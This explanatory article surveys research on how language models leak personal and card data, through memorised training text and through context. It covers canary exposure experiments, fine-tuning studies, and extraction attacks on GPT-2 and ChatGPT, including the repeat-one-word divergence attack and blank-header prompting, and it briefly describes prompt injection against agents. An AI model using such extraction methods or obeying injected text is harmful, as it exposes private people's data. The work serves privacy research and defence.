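# Extraction of personal and payment card data from chatbots, and the limits of data filtering

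## How a chatbot comes to hold personal data: training and context

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to write by processing an enormous amount of text. Some of that text is about real people, and many companies also connect their chatbots to customer files and email accounts. A chatbot can therefore hold personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. Many research papers call it personally identifiable information (PII). It includes names, phone numbers, addresses and payment card numbers, which usually have 16 digits.

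Researchers use "extraction" to mean getting a model to output data that it should withhold. The model may have memorised the data in training, or other software may have added it to the model's context while the model was answering. A common defence is data filtering, which means finding personal data in text and removing or masking it before the text is used. Filtering the training text does not protect a customer record that the chatbot looks up later.

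### Tokens and weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the public, gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The chatbot's software picks one token, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

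The probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Training starts from weights that give nearly random guesses. The training program then takes real text, looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real token would have scored higher. Written out, it tries to make this quantity small:

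loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a training text, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Correctly predicting someone's phone number lowers the loss in the same way as correctly predicting grammar. Developers usually train in stages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes pre-training on huge amounts of raw internet text, followed by fine-tuning on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant.

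Most, but not all, of what a model learns this way is general. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, gives an example. After "Mary had a little", a model will almost certainly predict "lamb". If one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might produce "wombat" instead. This is memorisation, in which a model gives a training sequence a much higher probability than it would have without seeing that sequence in training.

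Memorisation makes a model far more likely to output a particular string of digits. Suppose each digit is one token. A model that was not trained on a particular random 16-digit string gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the whole string has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. A model that has memorised the string might give each correct digit a probability of 99%, and would then produce the whole string about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

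A language model can repeat personal data from its training text. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a short, odd phrase and got back a real person's name, phone number, email address and physical address. OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of their training data, which is right in the sense that nobody could open a model and find a web page inside. But OpenAI's own page lists removing duplicate documents as a way to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

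### The context

The context is all the text available to a model while it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, developer documentation for the Claude models, includes in it the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message so far, documents, images and the results of tool calls. Some of these models accept up to a million tokens, enough for thousands of customer records. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a customer database or an email account. Its context grows as it works because each call adds its result. Many products also add notes about the user from earlier conversations.

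None of this changes the weights. But the software normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so a card number in the first message is still in the model's input at the twentieth unless something trims or summarises the conversation.

Language models also receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST points out, and this weakness matters a lot for agents. A retrieved email and the developer's rules both arrive as tokens, so a model may follow a sentence in the email that is worded like a command. Prompt injection is text written to make a model treat it as an instruction, against the wishes of the system's owner or user.

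### One card number, two routes

Take an invented card number, 1234 5678 9012 3452, and suppose it belongs to a customer of an online shop.

On the training route, the number ends up on a public web page, perhaps because the shop left an order file on an open server or the customer pasted a receipt into a forum. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the page, and a developer includes the copy in a training set. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a Truffle Security scan that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a web archive. OpenAI reports trillions of tokens of training data in a summary published under a California disclosure law, and acknowledges that some of it may include personal information.

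A model is much more likely to memorize a number that appears many times in its training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven older open models whose training data included the emails of the energy company Enron. Across 63 test runs, 8 of the 564 phone numbers that occurred once in that data came out at least once (1.4%), as did 375 of the 1,425 that occurred 46 times or more (26%). Mireshghallah and Li think people overrate the risk from pre-training, partly because exact extraction usually needs repetition. They worry more about fine-tuning, where developers train a model on a small dataset several times. A card number on one obscure page is therefore probably fairly safe, unlike one in a file that people have copied all over the web. It may be less safe in bigger models, since the largest model in the Enron test had only 6 billion weights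 and the larger models generally leaked more.

Anyone who can send text to the model could obtain the number, even if they have never seen the page. For a public chatbot, that means almost anyone. Someone who downloads a model with open weights has more ways to extract the number, because they can read the token probabilities directly and retrain the model.

Deleting the page keeps it out of later crawls, but the archived copy remains, and so do the weights of any model already trained on it. To remove one record's influence with confidence, a developer has to retrain the model, either from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the record was used in training. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights instead, but NIST cites attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask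 the company to keep their data out of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI decides case by case and doesn't guarantee approval, and the process doesn't remove data from websites or search engines. Unlike most personal data, a memorised card number can be made useless for new purchases, because the bank can cancel the card.

The main defences on this route come before or during training. OpenAI describes leaving out sites that collect personal data, removing duplicates, and then running a tool that detects and masks personal data in what remains. A developer can also use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model, though Carlini warns that it won't prevent memorisation of content repeated often enough. After training, the remaining defences are teaching the model to refuse requests for personal data and checking its output.

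On the context route, the same card number is in the shop's customer database and never appears on the web. When the customer asks the shop's chatbot about a refund, the chatbot queries the database and receives the whole record, including the card number. The record becomes part of the context. The model can then reproduce the number without having seen it repeatedly, because it can copy it from the context.

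Personal data in a chatbot's context can leak to whoever is in the conversation, who should be the customer but may be an impostor, and to anyone who can plant text where the agent will read it. A stranger using the same model elsewhere can't get it. NIST notes that users can sometimes get full database rows that the operator meant the model only to summarise, just by asking for them. Planted text is more dangerous when the agent can also send messages. Mireshghallah and Li warn about the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

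Deletion works much better on this route. Once the shop removes the number from its database, no later lookup can return it. But copies may survive in conversation logs and stored notes. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations for up to ten years if users had rated them.

The shop can make the database return only the last four digits, or a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for a set merchant, amount or period. It can check who is asking before it looks anything up, scan text on the way into and out of the model, and instruct the model not to reveal card numbers. Cleaning the training data does not help here, because the card number comes from the database. NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, which seems to favour defences that keep the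 number out of the context.

The two routes can also overlap. A number that someone types into a consumer chatbot starts in the context, but it can end up in the weights if the provider trains later models on its users' conversations. By September 2025, the major providers that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed did this with ordinary consumer accounts unless the user opted out. A chatbot with web search can also read the number from the leaked page while it answers. In that case the number comes through the context, so taking the page down does help.

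### Why a valid card number may be an invented one

A card number in a chatbot's answer can look valid without belonging to anyone. ANSI, the US standards body, divides a card number into an issuer prefix, an individual account number and a check digit. iTeh Standards' summary of the international standard, *ISO/IEC 7812-1:2017*, gives the prefix 8 digits (earlier editions had 6) and allows up to 19 digits in all. In the invented number 1234567890123452, 12345678 is the prefix, 9012345 identifies the account, and the final 2 is the check digit.

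The check digit is meant to catch typing errors, using a rule called the Luhn check. The rule doubles every second digit, starting from the second-to-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the digits that weren't doubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
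|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The second row adds up to 60, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. The first fifteen digits contribute 58, which means the last digit must be 2. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits works, so about one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. A model that made up a thousand of them would produce around a hundred "valid" card numbers.

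Passing the Luhn check is weak evidence that a card number is real, since it raises the odds by at most a factor of ten. A number that fails can still reveal most of a real one, because the check catches every single-digit error. If a model reproduced fifteen digits of a real card correctly and got one wrong, the result would fail.

Invented values are common. Makhlouf and colleagues sent one small model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, 5,000 prompts per run. An average run produced 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which 27 matched the Enron data, and 939 formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 matched. The true counts may be higher, since the researchers could check only against Enron, but counting every string in the right format would have overstated the leak many times over. A real value can also be the wrong answer. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number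 in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked for a train company's number and got a private person's.

A match with the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised the value. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with reference models trained on entirely different data, and finds that the reference models can also reproduce most of the supposedly memorised strings, because those strings are predictable. An email address in the pattern first name, dot, last name may be predictable in the same way. A card number is a better test because it is much harder to guess. Someone who knows the prefix and can calculate the check digit still has to guess seven account digits, with a one in ten million chance of being right, so a model that gives a particular customer's full number almost certainly got it from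 some source.

### Inference and ordinary software leaks

People often confuse extraction with inference, where a model works out a fact about someone from clues. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss a short post that complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, places a visit to the mall "before Maghrib", and recalls watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. From this, a reader or a model can guess that the writer lives in Qatar, is about 28 to 33 years old and is probably Muslim. They also infer from the tea and snacks that the writer is male, which looks much shakier. These guesses don't require a memorised or revealed secret, and a filter that masks names and numbers would leave all these clues in place. Card numbers can't be inferred this way, because what people write about their day gives no hint of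 the digits a bank assigned them.

The ordinary software around a model can also leak data. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories and secret keys. A flaw that became public in July 2025 let users of Meta's chatbot see other people's prompts and answers. Mireshghallah and Li classify such cases as not directly involving the model. Preventing these leaks requires securing the server, since neither filtering the training data nor improving the model's behavior would have stopped them.

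### What different studies can show

Research has concentrated on the training route. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 AI privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. It put 48.4% of them under leaks of training data and only 2.0% under leaks through context and agents. More work on agents has appeared since, but research on training data leaks has a much longer history.

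Some researchers plant a canary, an invented secret, in training data and measure its exposure, which is roughly how far the model ranks it above other secrets of the same form. Because they control the secret and the number of copies, they can show what causes memorisation, but the secret is artificial. Other researchers attack finished models to look for real people's data. These attacks prove that a model can output real data, but they usually give only a minimum for the amount, because researchers count only what they find and verify.

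Filter tests measure how much of the personal data in human-labelled text a filter catches. To find out how much of the missed data can be extracted from a model, researchers have to train one on the filtered text and then attack it, which is slower and more expensive.

Researchers study leaks from a chatbot's context by giving a model a secret and a reason to keep it, then measuring how often the model reveals it under different kinds of pressure. Demonstrations against real products show that leaks can happen outside the laboratory, but rarely show how often. Trials of defences in running systems are the most relevant to a shop with a chatbot, but their results depend on which attacks the testers thought to try.

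## Experiments that plant a secret in the training data

When a chatbot gives out a real card number, an outsider rarely knows how many copies of it were in the training data, or whether the model could have got it some other way. Researchers can avoid both uncertainties by planting a canary, a randomly generated number that they add to the training text a chosen number of times. After training the model, they measure how much more likely it is to produce the canary than other numbers that could have been generated.

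The planted number has to be random, because a model can produce a predictable string without having memorised it. If the model gives that number a higher probability than other random numbers, the planted copies are the cause. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) makes this point about models that generate artificial patient records. Such a model could produce a plausible diagnosis from one patient's file or from general medical patterns, but it could only get a random code from the file.

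### Exposure

The probability that a model gives to a secret is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends so much on the model and the wording. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, the study that began this line of work, compare the secret with other secrets of the same form. They write a sentence with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fill the blanks at random and plant the result. After training, they sort all the possible fillings from most to least probable according to the model. The planted number's position in that list is its rank, and

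exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

Exposure is measured in bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed by someone who tries the candidate numbers in the order the model ranks them, from most to least likely. A number that was never in the training data typically lands around the middle of that ranking, which gives it an exposure of about 1.

If an attacker knows the six-digit issuer prefix of a 16-digit card number and calculates the check digit, nine digits remain unknown, which leaves 10⁹ (one billion) possible numbers. If the planted number ranks first among them, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits.

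| Rank among a billion card numbers | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

The eight-digit prefixes of the current standard leave only seven free digits, so the top-ranked number would have an exposure of 23.3 bits. The maximum for a four-digit code is 13.3 bits. Exposures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the secrets had the same number of possible values.

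Calculating a billion probabilities is slow, so researchers often calculate only a sample and fit a curve to it. The estimate can exceed the true maximum, which helps distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead of the rest.

A secret can have the highest possible exposure and still not appear when someone types the opening words. In one early model, the planted number 281265017 ranked first out of a billion possible numbers, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a program that always chose the most probable next digit would have got the first digit wrong. When Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, supplied the first four digits, the model completed the other five correctly.

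### The first experiments

That model had about 600,000 weights and learned from the Penn Treebank, a 5 MB collection of financial news, to predict text one character at a time. Carlini reports that after planting a single card number in this collection, the researchers could extract the whole number from the trained model. The paper itself describes the same kind of test with a nine-digit US Social Security number. Given the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest, and it did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment.

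Extracting a card number without knowing any of its digits is harder, because there are 10¹⁶ strings to try. Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking them all would take one ordinary graphics processor 4,100 years. They wrote a search that builds the number digit by digit and always extends the most probable partial number found so far. For example, a model might give a first digit of 0 a probability of 50% and a first digit of 2 a probability of 40%. If all ten digits are equally likely after the 0, each two-digit string starting with 0 has a probability of 5%. If an 8 has a 90% chance of following the 2, then 28 has a probability of 36%. The search extends the 0 first, but the resulting strings are all less probable than 2, so it extends the 2 next and reaches 28.

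For a nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Carlini puts the figure for 16-digit card numbers in the tens of thousands. The search always found a nine-digit canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31, so exposure predicts whether this attack will succeed. But the attack needs the model's probabilities, and many deployed products return only text.

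The researchers then looked for secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron emails, which a US regulator released during an investigation, include card and Social Security numbers. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate model on the emails of each person who had sent at least one such number. Within a few hours, the search recovered two of the four card numbers and one of the six Social Security numbers. The recovered card numbers had exposures of 52 and 48 bits, close to the maximum of about 53 for 16 unknown digits. The two card numbers it missed had exposures of 36 and 29 bits. Even the least exposed of the ten secrets scored 10 bits, far more than chance would give. These conditions favored an attacker, since each model was trained on a few megabytes of one person's mail and the researchers knew the format of the secrets.

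Overfitting does not explain this memorisation. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, but Carlini and colleagues found that stopping training before then did not prevent memorisation. On a tenth of the Penn Treebank, the canary's exposure was 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In a run on a twentieth of the corpus, exposure peaked after ten passes, which was also when the model did best on new text. Common remedies for overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, left the canary extractable. Of the defences they tried, only differential privacy prevented the memorisation.

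The model was also too small to store the whole corpus. The canary still ranked first after the researchers cut each weight from 32 bits to 8, which shrank the model to about 0.6 MB. The training text takes up 1.7 MB even when compressed.

The same method gave a much more reassuring result on a real product, Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings to people writing emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random word sequences in its training data between 1 and 10,000 times. The sequences planted the fewest times left no measurable trace among about a billion sequences. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of possible phrases but still far too low for the search to find.

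### Copies, corpus size and timing

The contrast between Smart Compose and the Penn Treebank suggests that a secret is safer in a larger body of text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this on modern language models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They planted invented biographies in this text, with names, birthdays, email addresses and random identification codes, and randomly chose how many copies of each to include, from 0 to 256.

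When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies, an attacker who already knew most facts about a person could get the missing one from the 8-billion-weight model nearly 100% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because in the easiest version the model only had to rank a list of candidate answers. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The model memorised less when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens. Commercial models train on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), but they are also often bigger, and Wei and colleagues found that the larger model memorised from fewer copies.

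The timing of the copies also mattered. The finished 1-billion-weight model showed no sign of having memorised biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when the biographies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread through the whole run.

Rewording the biographies gave no protection. When each biography was repeated many times, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at answering questions about a person from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. A tool that deletes only identical documents would miss those paraphrases.

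### Fine-tuning on customer records

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support conversations usually has a small dataset, so each record influences the weights more. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number, with each of the 2,000 included one to five times. It then gave the models the text that came before each number and counted exact matches.

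| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

By comparison, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 1.4% of the phone numbers that occurred once in pre-training data, though they used a different attack. Pre-training may also explain some of the fine-tuning result, because the Enron emails are a standard public dataset and the models may already have been trained on the same phone numbers.

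*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) adds invented personal data to medical and legal conversations. The attacker tries to recover a particular person's email address, city or date of birth. The model gives common cities and dates a high probability whoever the person is, so the attack looks for values that become more probable when the prompt mentions the target. Even limited knowledge of the person's symptoms or legal dispute can make the attack substantially more successful. The best-informed attacker in the study has the target's record with the personal data removed. So if a company trains on raw records and later releases a filtered copy, the copy could help someone recover the personal data that was removed.

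Filtering can backfire in another way. Fine-tuning data usually consists of inputs, such as customers' messages, and the replies the model should learn to write. The loss typically counts only the reply. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted 64 four-digit codes in an email-rewriting task. The code was always in the reply. In some runs it was also in the input email, while in others the word "redacted" replaced it there.

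After 64 repetitions, the researchers gave the models the same emails with the codes masked. The models trained on masked inputs recovered all 64 codes, while those trained on visible codes recovered none. The result was the same for four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

The training loss helps explain the difference. When the code is in the input, the model can predict it by copying, so storing it in the weights would do little to lower the loss. The model can't copy a code that is hidden in the input but still appears in the reply, so it can lower its loss only by learning which code belongs to which email.

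Schwarzschild and colleagues got similar results on a task closer to a company's real work. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to sort bank customers' questions by topic, which raised its accuracy from 56% to more than 91%. Among the 10,003 training examples, they planted invented customer names with four-digit request references. Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances when the references were masked in the input, but was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances when they were visible. When the researchers put a different reference in the input, the model trained on visible references copied the new one every time.

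Vision models that read longer codes from screenshots showed the same pattern. In one of them, four appearances were enough to reach maximum exposure when the screenshot hid the code, while 128 produced almost none when the code was readable. If the input contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary digits, exposure was generally between these two levels.

Suppose a shop filters its support conversations before fine-tuning. If the filter masks a card number in the customer's message but misses it where the agent repeats it in the reply, the training data recreates the condition in which these models memorised the most. Masking both leaves no number to memorise. The OpenAI researchers didn't test a real filter or real card numbers, but their results are a good reason to check the replies at least as carefully as the messages.

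In the same experiments, a canary's exposure also varied widely when its number of copies stayed the same. In the banking task, with a constant learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), eight early appearances gave a median exposure of 3.7 bits and eight late ones gave the maximum of 13.3. When the learning rate shrank during the run, as it often does in practice, eight late appearances gave only 1.3 bits. Exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. Four appearances gave 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but 13.3 when the run also included canaries with other numbers of appearances.

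Canary experiments are good at showing that repeating a secret in the training data causes memorisation, and how the effect grows with the number of copies. But they don't measure how often a finished product gives out real secrets, because the researcher decides what to plant, how often, and what to ask afterwards. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their results don't calibrate the risk for real private records. A company therefore can't plant a few canaries, find nothing and conclude that its customers' data is safe.

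### Fine-tuning on medical records

Models trained on medical records might reveal diagnoses as well as numbers. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added an invented patient identifier to each of a set of real published case reports and fine-tuned models to state the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis given only the identifier, which a model could reliably answer only if it had memorised the link between the two. They ran similar tests on invented job applications and on student essays containing names and contact details. One of their measures compares each model with another trained on the other half of the data.

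Memorisation was higher with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and longer training. Most developers stop training when the model stops improving on held-out text. In these experiments, memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times that long, so stopping early prevented much of it. Carlini and colleagues had seen no further rise after the model stopped improving, but they were tracking a single canary that already ranked first, so its rank could not improve.

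Early stopping protects rare secrets least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised those 20 numbers almost perfectly while its overall loss looked normal. Training continued because the other 1,980 examples kept improving the overall score, and each extra pass repeated the 20 numbers. A model might well memorise a few card numbers in a large file of support conversations in the same way.

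Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also varied how hard it was to work out the right answer. When the answer followed a rule simple enough for the model to learn, the model had memorised almost nothing by the time it did best on held-out text, but when it couldn't find the rule, it memorised the individual answers. This fits the OpenAI results, since in both studies the models memorised what they couldn't copy or work out. But having the answer in the input may not prevent memorisation if training goes on too long. The job applicants' contact details were in the input, and memorisation still rose when training continued past the point of best performance on held-out text. The measures pick up small differences in probability, so this rise doesn't mean that anyone could have extracted the details.

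Tests on real hospital records have found much less leakage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. People's names were in the summaries but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and took its most probable continuation.

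| Model | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 |

Only two of the seven models produced more correct names after fine-tuning. The hospital's records were private, so the 51 names that Gemma 3 12B got right beforehand were presumably lucky guesses or names it picked up from the surrounding text. Without the first column, they would have looked like leaks. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes the same precaution in a study of 10,000 real patient records, where researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the originals and checked each suspected leak by hand.

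When Szep and colleagues also supplied the first letter of the name, the smallest Llama model's correct answers rose from 25 to 91. But these covered only 15 different names in both cases, so the fine-tuned model was mostly repeating the same ones. The number of times a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it appeared in the output. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. In a canary experiment, both factors can be the same for every secret, which makes the number of copies look more important than it may be in real files.

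The hospital results are less informative about card numbers. A model can guess a common surname but not a customer's card number, which is closer to a canary in that respect. On the other hand, the names in these records were never in the text that the models learned to write, whereas a card number is in that text when a support agent reads it back to a customer.

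## Recovering real personal data from trained models

Real phone numbers and addresses are harder to find than planted canaries, because the researcher doesn't know in advance exactly what to look for and has to tell real details apart from ones the model invented. Researchers usually get the model to produce a lot of text, pick out the passages it probably memorised, and then check those against the training data, or against the web if the training data is secret.

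One way to extract training text from a model is to let it write freely from an arbitrary starting point, which requires no knowledge of the training data. Another is to give it the beginning of a real training passage and see whether it completes the passage. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared the two methods on an open model with 6 billion weights and found that each missed passages the other found. The model completed 5,010 of the passages they tested, but only 36% of those also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of free writing. Another 618 appeared in the free writing even though the model had failed to complete them.

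A model gives a high probability to memorised passages, but also to dull text such as a phrase repeated many times. To tell them apart, researchers compare the model's probability with a second estimate of how predictable the text is, either from another language model or from a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text much more than varied text. A passage is suspicious if the model gives it a much higher probability than the second estimate suggests. More elaborate formulas seem to add little. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, researchers generated 20 possible endings for each training passage, and most ranking formulas did about as well as choosing the most probable ending.

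### GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, were the first to recover real personal data from a large model they had not trained, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, after removing duplicate documents. The model's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, and many people took such a small gap to mean that a model had not memorised specific training examples.

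The researchers generated text in three ways and ranked it in six ways, then took 100 passages that seemed likely to be copied from the training data from each of the 18 combinations. They checked these 1,800 passages with OpenAI's help and found that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. The most successful combination had a rate of 67%. The copied text included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs, computer code and long random identifiers.

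Some of these strings came from a single document, but the model was still trained on them many times, because one page can repeat a string and OpenAI's training run went through the data about 12 times. A phone number that occurred ten times on one page would have appeared in training about 120 times.

The person whose full contact details the model reproduced had published them as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count this as a privacy problem, because the model reproduces the details in a setting unrelated to the project. Models can also output memorised text without an attacker. OpenAI had published 1,000 sample texts from GPT-3, the next model, and the researchers found at least one memorised passage among them.

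### ChatGPT

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to answer questions as an assistant, which makes extraction harder. When Nasr and colleagues tried the older approach on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only 0.02% of 50 million generated tokens belonged to a copied passage, compared with 0.85% for a closely related model without the chat training. From these figures alone, the chat training would appear to have worked.

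They then found that when asked to repeat one word endlessly, the chatbot began to write something else after a few hundred repetitions. Most of this was nonsense, but a small part came straight from the training data. In the related model, the probability of repeating the word once more fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. This happened only with words that are a single token.

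The researchers suspect that a long run of one token affects the model the same way as the marker that separates documents in its training text. Models learn to ignore everything before that marker, so the chatbot may have stopped treating the text as a conversation. Measurements inside another model, LLaMA 7B, fit this explanation, but that model didn't leak any training data when it broke down, so the explanation is still a guess.

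Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different training passages with $200 of queries. The longest was a terms-of-service agreement of over 4,000 characters. Another was a bitcoin address, a random string that the model couldn't plausibly have produced by chance. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers checked the output against 9 terabytes of text from four public datasets and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row. Such long matches are rarely coincidences, but the method misses anything outside those datasets. The researchers found 150 of 494 outputs on the web by searching Google by hand, but only 70 of the 494 in their own collection.

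The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal data and found that 16.9% contained personal data matching the public datasets. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data. The paper gives the number of people affected only as "dozens", so the 16.9% probably includes many web addresses and repeated contact details.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had leaked. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without chat training completed 75%. The chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text, so a company testing its own chatbot with an ordinary completion test would have missed nearly all of it.

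Nobody knows how much more text ChatGPT had memorised. One statistical method gives a minimum of 1.5 million memorised passages, but the researchers think it works badly with so few samples. Their larger estimate, hundreds of millions of passages, assumes that ChatGPT follows the same curve as a much smaller open model.

OpenAI worked with the researchers on a fix. By November 2023, it was filtering prompts that repeated a single token, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*, from December 2023, describes ChatGPT flagging such requests as violations of its terms. These measures block one kind of prompt but leave the memorised text in the weights. The conference version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo the effect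 of chat training and reports extracting thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

### Open models, size and repetition

Researchers need the training data to measure what share of personal data a model has memorised, so most of this work uses open models. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same public dataset, the Pile. They searched the Pile for personal data with their software, checked 1,750 of the results by hand, and kept the 483 that were genuine. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and recorded whether the model's most probable continuation contained the item exactly.

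The largest model reproduced 13.6% of the items and the smallest 2.7%. The table gives the results by type of data, including IP addresses, which are numbers that identify devices on the internet.

| Weights | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
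| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The samples are small. The largest model's percentages work out to 42 of 214 email addresses correct, but only 2 of 61 phone numbers without a country code and 4 of 81 with one. Email accuracy clearly rises with model size, but the phone counts are too small to show a trend either way.

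Makhlouf and colleagues extracted personal data from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, without giving it any training text. They sent it 5,000 email headers with every field blank, and an average run produced 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron messages in its training data. Prompting it instead with the first words of real Enron emails produced only slightly more email addresses (413), but more than doubled the number of real phone numbers, from 76 to 180. Blank headers probably work so well because they look like the start of the emails the model learned from.

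With blank headers, the number of real email addresses per run rose from 1 for the smallest Pythia model tested, with 70 million weights, to 6, 88 and 263 for the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. The share of generated addresses that were real also rose, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia and 7.5% for GPT-J. But these two larger models also invented many more addresses, about 6,100 and 4,600 per run compared with fewer than 400 for the smallest, because they wrote far more text that looked like an email address.

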